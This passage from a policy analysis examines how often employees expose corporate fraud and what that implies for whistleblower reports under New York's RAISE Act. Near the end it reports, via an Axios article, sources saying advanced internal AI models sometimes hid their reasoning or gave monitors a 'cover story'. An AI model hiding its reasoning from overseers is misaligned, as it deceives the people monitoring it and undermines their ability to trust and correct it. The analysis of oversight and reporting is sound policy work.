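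The state could also accuse the company of fraud under Section 63(12), which covers misrepresentation and concealment. New York courts don't require proof of intent to deceive in such cases, so the state would avoid some of the argument about the RAISE Act's good-faith exception. A court could order the company to stop the fraud, but the state would still have to prove a violation of the RAISE Act to obtain that act's penalties.

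### How often employees expose corporate fraud

Fraud is the best comparison, because companies also have reasons to hide it and employees often see it first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on a range of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than mainly on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

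Their 2007 working paper, which covered companies with more than $750 million in assets, gives these figures:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Employees were therefore an important source but exposed fewer than one fraud in five. The study can't show how many frauds employees knew about and never reported, because it covers only cases that came to light.

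Employees could expose a larger share of false claims about AI tests than of corporate fraud. Auditors must examine a public company's accounts, and investors can sometimes detect fraud from published figures, but nobody has a similar duty to inspect a developer's test logs. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2007 paper, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterward. New York would probably depend less on employees if it required an outside audit.

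However, the RAISE Act offers no reward for reporting, so an estimate based on fields that pay whistleblowers would be too optimistic. Dyck and colleagues found that financial incentives help explain why employees come forward. Rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) used government records of whistleblower allegations and found that cases with whistleblowers began sooner and led to higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Part of this could be because employees report the most serious frauds. Whistleblowers may still speed up AI cases, since investigators who know which log to request can skip much of the search. The finding on penalties applies less well to AI because the RAISE Act caps them.

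### New York cases that insiders began

The Attorney General's office acts on inside information. In 2025 the non-profit Community Options agreed to repay more than $5 million that it had improperly billed to Medicaid. A former employee started the case and will receive part of the money, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Recovers Over $5 Million From Nonprofit* (2025).

A whistleblower, who may not have been an employee, also prompted the investigation of the travel company Fareportal, which had taken inflated tax deductions despite warnings from outside accountants. Fareportal and its affiliates agreed to pay $4.5 million, about $1 million of which will go to the whistleblower, according to Hudson Valley Press' *Attorney General James Secures $4.5 Million from Travel Agencies* (2026).

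Both cases began under false claims laws, which let a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The person usually has a lawyer who has already organised the evidence, and the lawsuit can continue even if the state declines to take it over. A RAISE Act tip has neither advantage, and the office can decline to pursue it if it is busy with chatbot safety or online scams.

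A reward on the same scale would also be small. The Fareportal whistleblower's share was about 22 per cent, which would be about $220,000 of a $1 million RAISE Act penalty. That is roughly a tenth of the $2.3 million that the dismissed tester lost in the earlier example. Offsetting a senior researcher's risk would require much larger rewards or higher penalties.

### What AI employees have said so far

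Many AI employees are worried about safety. According to Gantt, an anonymous 2024 survey found concern among staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic about their employers' approach. Employees who are worried may still not be willing to report, because that depends on having specific evidence and trusting the recipient.

More recent evidence comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

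The companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

The number of sources is evidence that people with inside knowledge will talk, but not that two dozen employees would write to the Attorney General. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, and they went to a journalist, who could publish their concerns within weeks without asking them to identify a law. They also took a legal risk, because Section 740 probably doesn't protect interviews.

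Most of what they described wouldn't support a RAISE Act case by itself, because a company can develop a model that its staff consider dangerous without violating the act. An employee who wants the company to stop training may also see little point in a report that could lead to a $1 million penalty years later.

One detail in the report is closer to a legal violation. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. From January, a developer would have to report this behavior to the DFS office if it met the act's definition of a critical safety incident. A company's public description of its monitoring as reliable could also be misleading if the company knew about the behavior. The Attorney General could use the article as a reason to question both companies, but would still need an employee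 or internal records to establish what happened in a particular model.

### What may keep reports down

Few of the people who run safety tests work in New York, and SB 53 gives those in California good reasons to contact their own state first. New York might therefore learn of a false system card only after California had begun an inquiry. New York could still bring a RAISE Act case if the model was available there, but the employee's report would have led to it indirectly.

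The employer-notice rule will prevent some cases because companies will correct the card before release, which is better for the public than a penalty. Other cases will never start because the rule will deter employees who would have written to the state anonymously but won't identify themselves to a manager.

Career risk may matter more than either. Few companies train frontier models, and a researcher who becomes known for reporting one of them may struggle to find similar work at another. Section 740 can compensate for a lost job but probably can't make a rival hire the person. Employees with a lot of unvested equity also have a reason to wait until it vests, and by then the logs may be gone and the model may have been replaced.

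The Attorney General could encourage more reports without new legislation. Her office could publish examples of the evidence it needs, explain when it can keep a name confidential, and offer employees' lawyers a quick preliminary conversation. It could also publish the number of AI tips it receives and how many lead to subpoenas, without identifying anyone. When the portal opened in 2019, the office didn't say whether it would report on any increase in complaints, according to Maimin and McGee. These figures would let legislators see whether employees were staying silent or the office lacked the staff to pursue good tips it was receiving.
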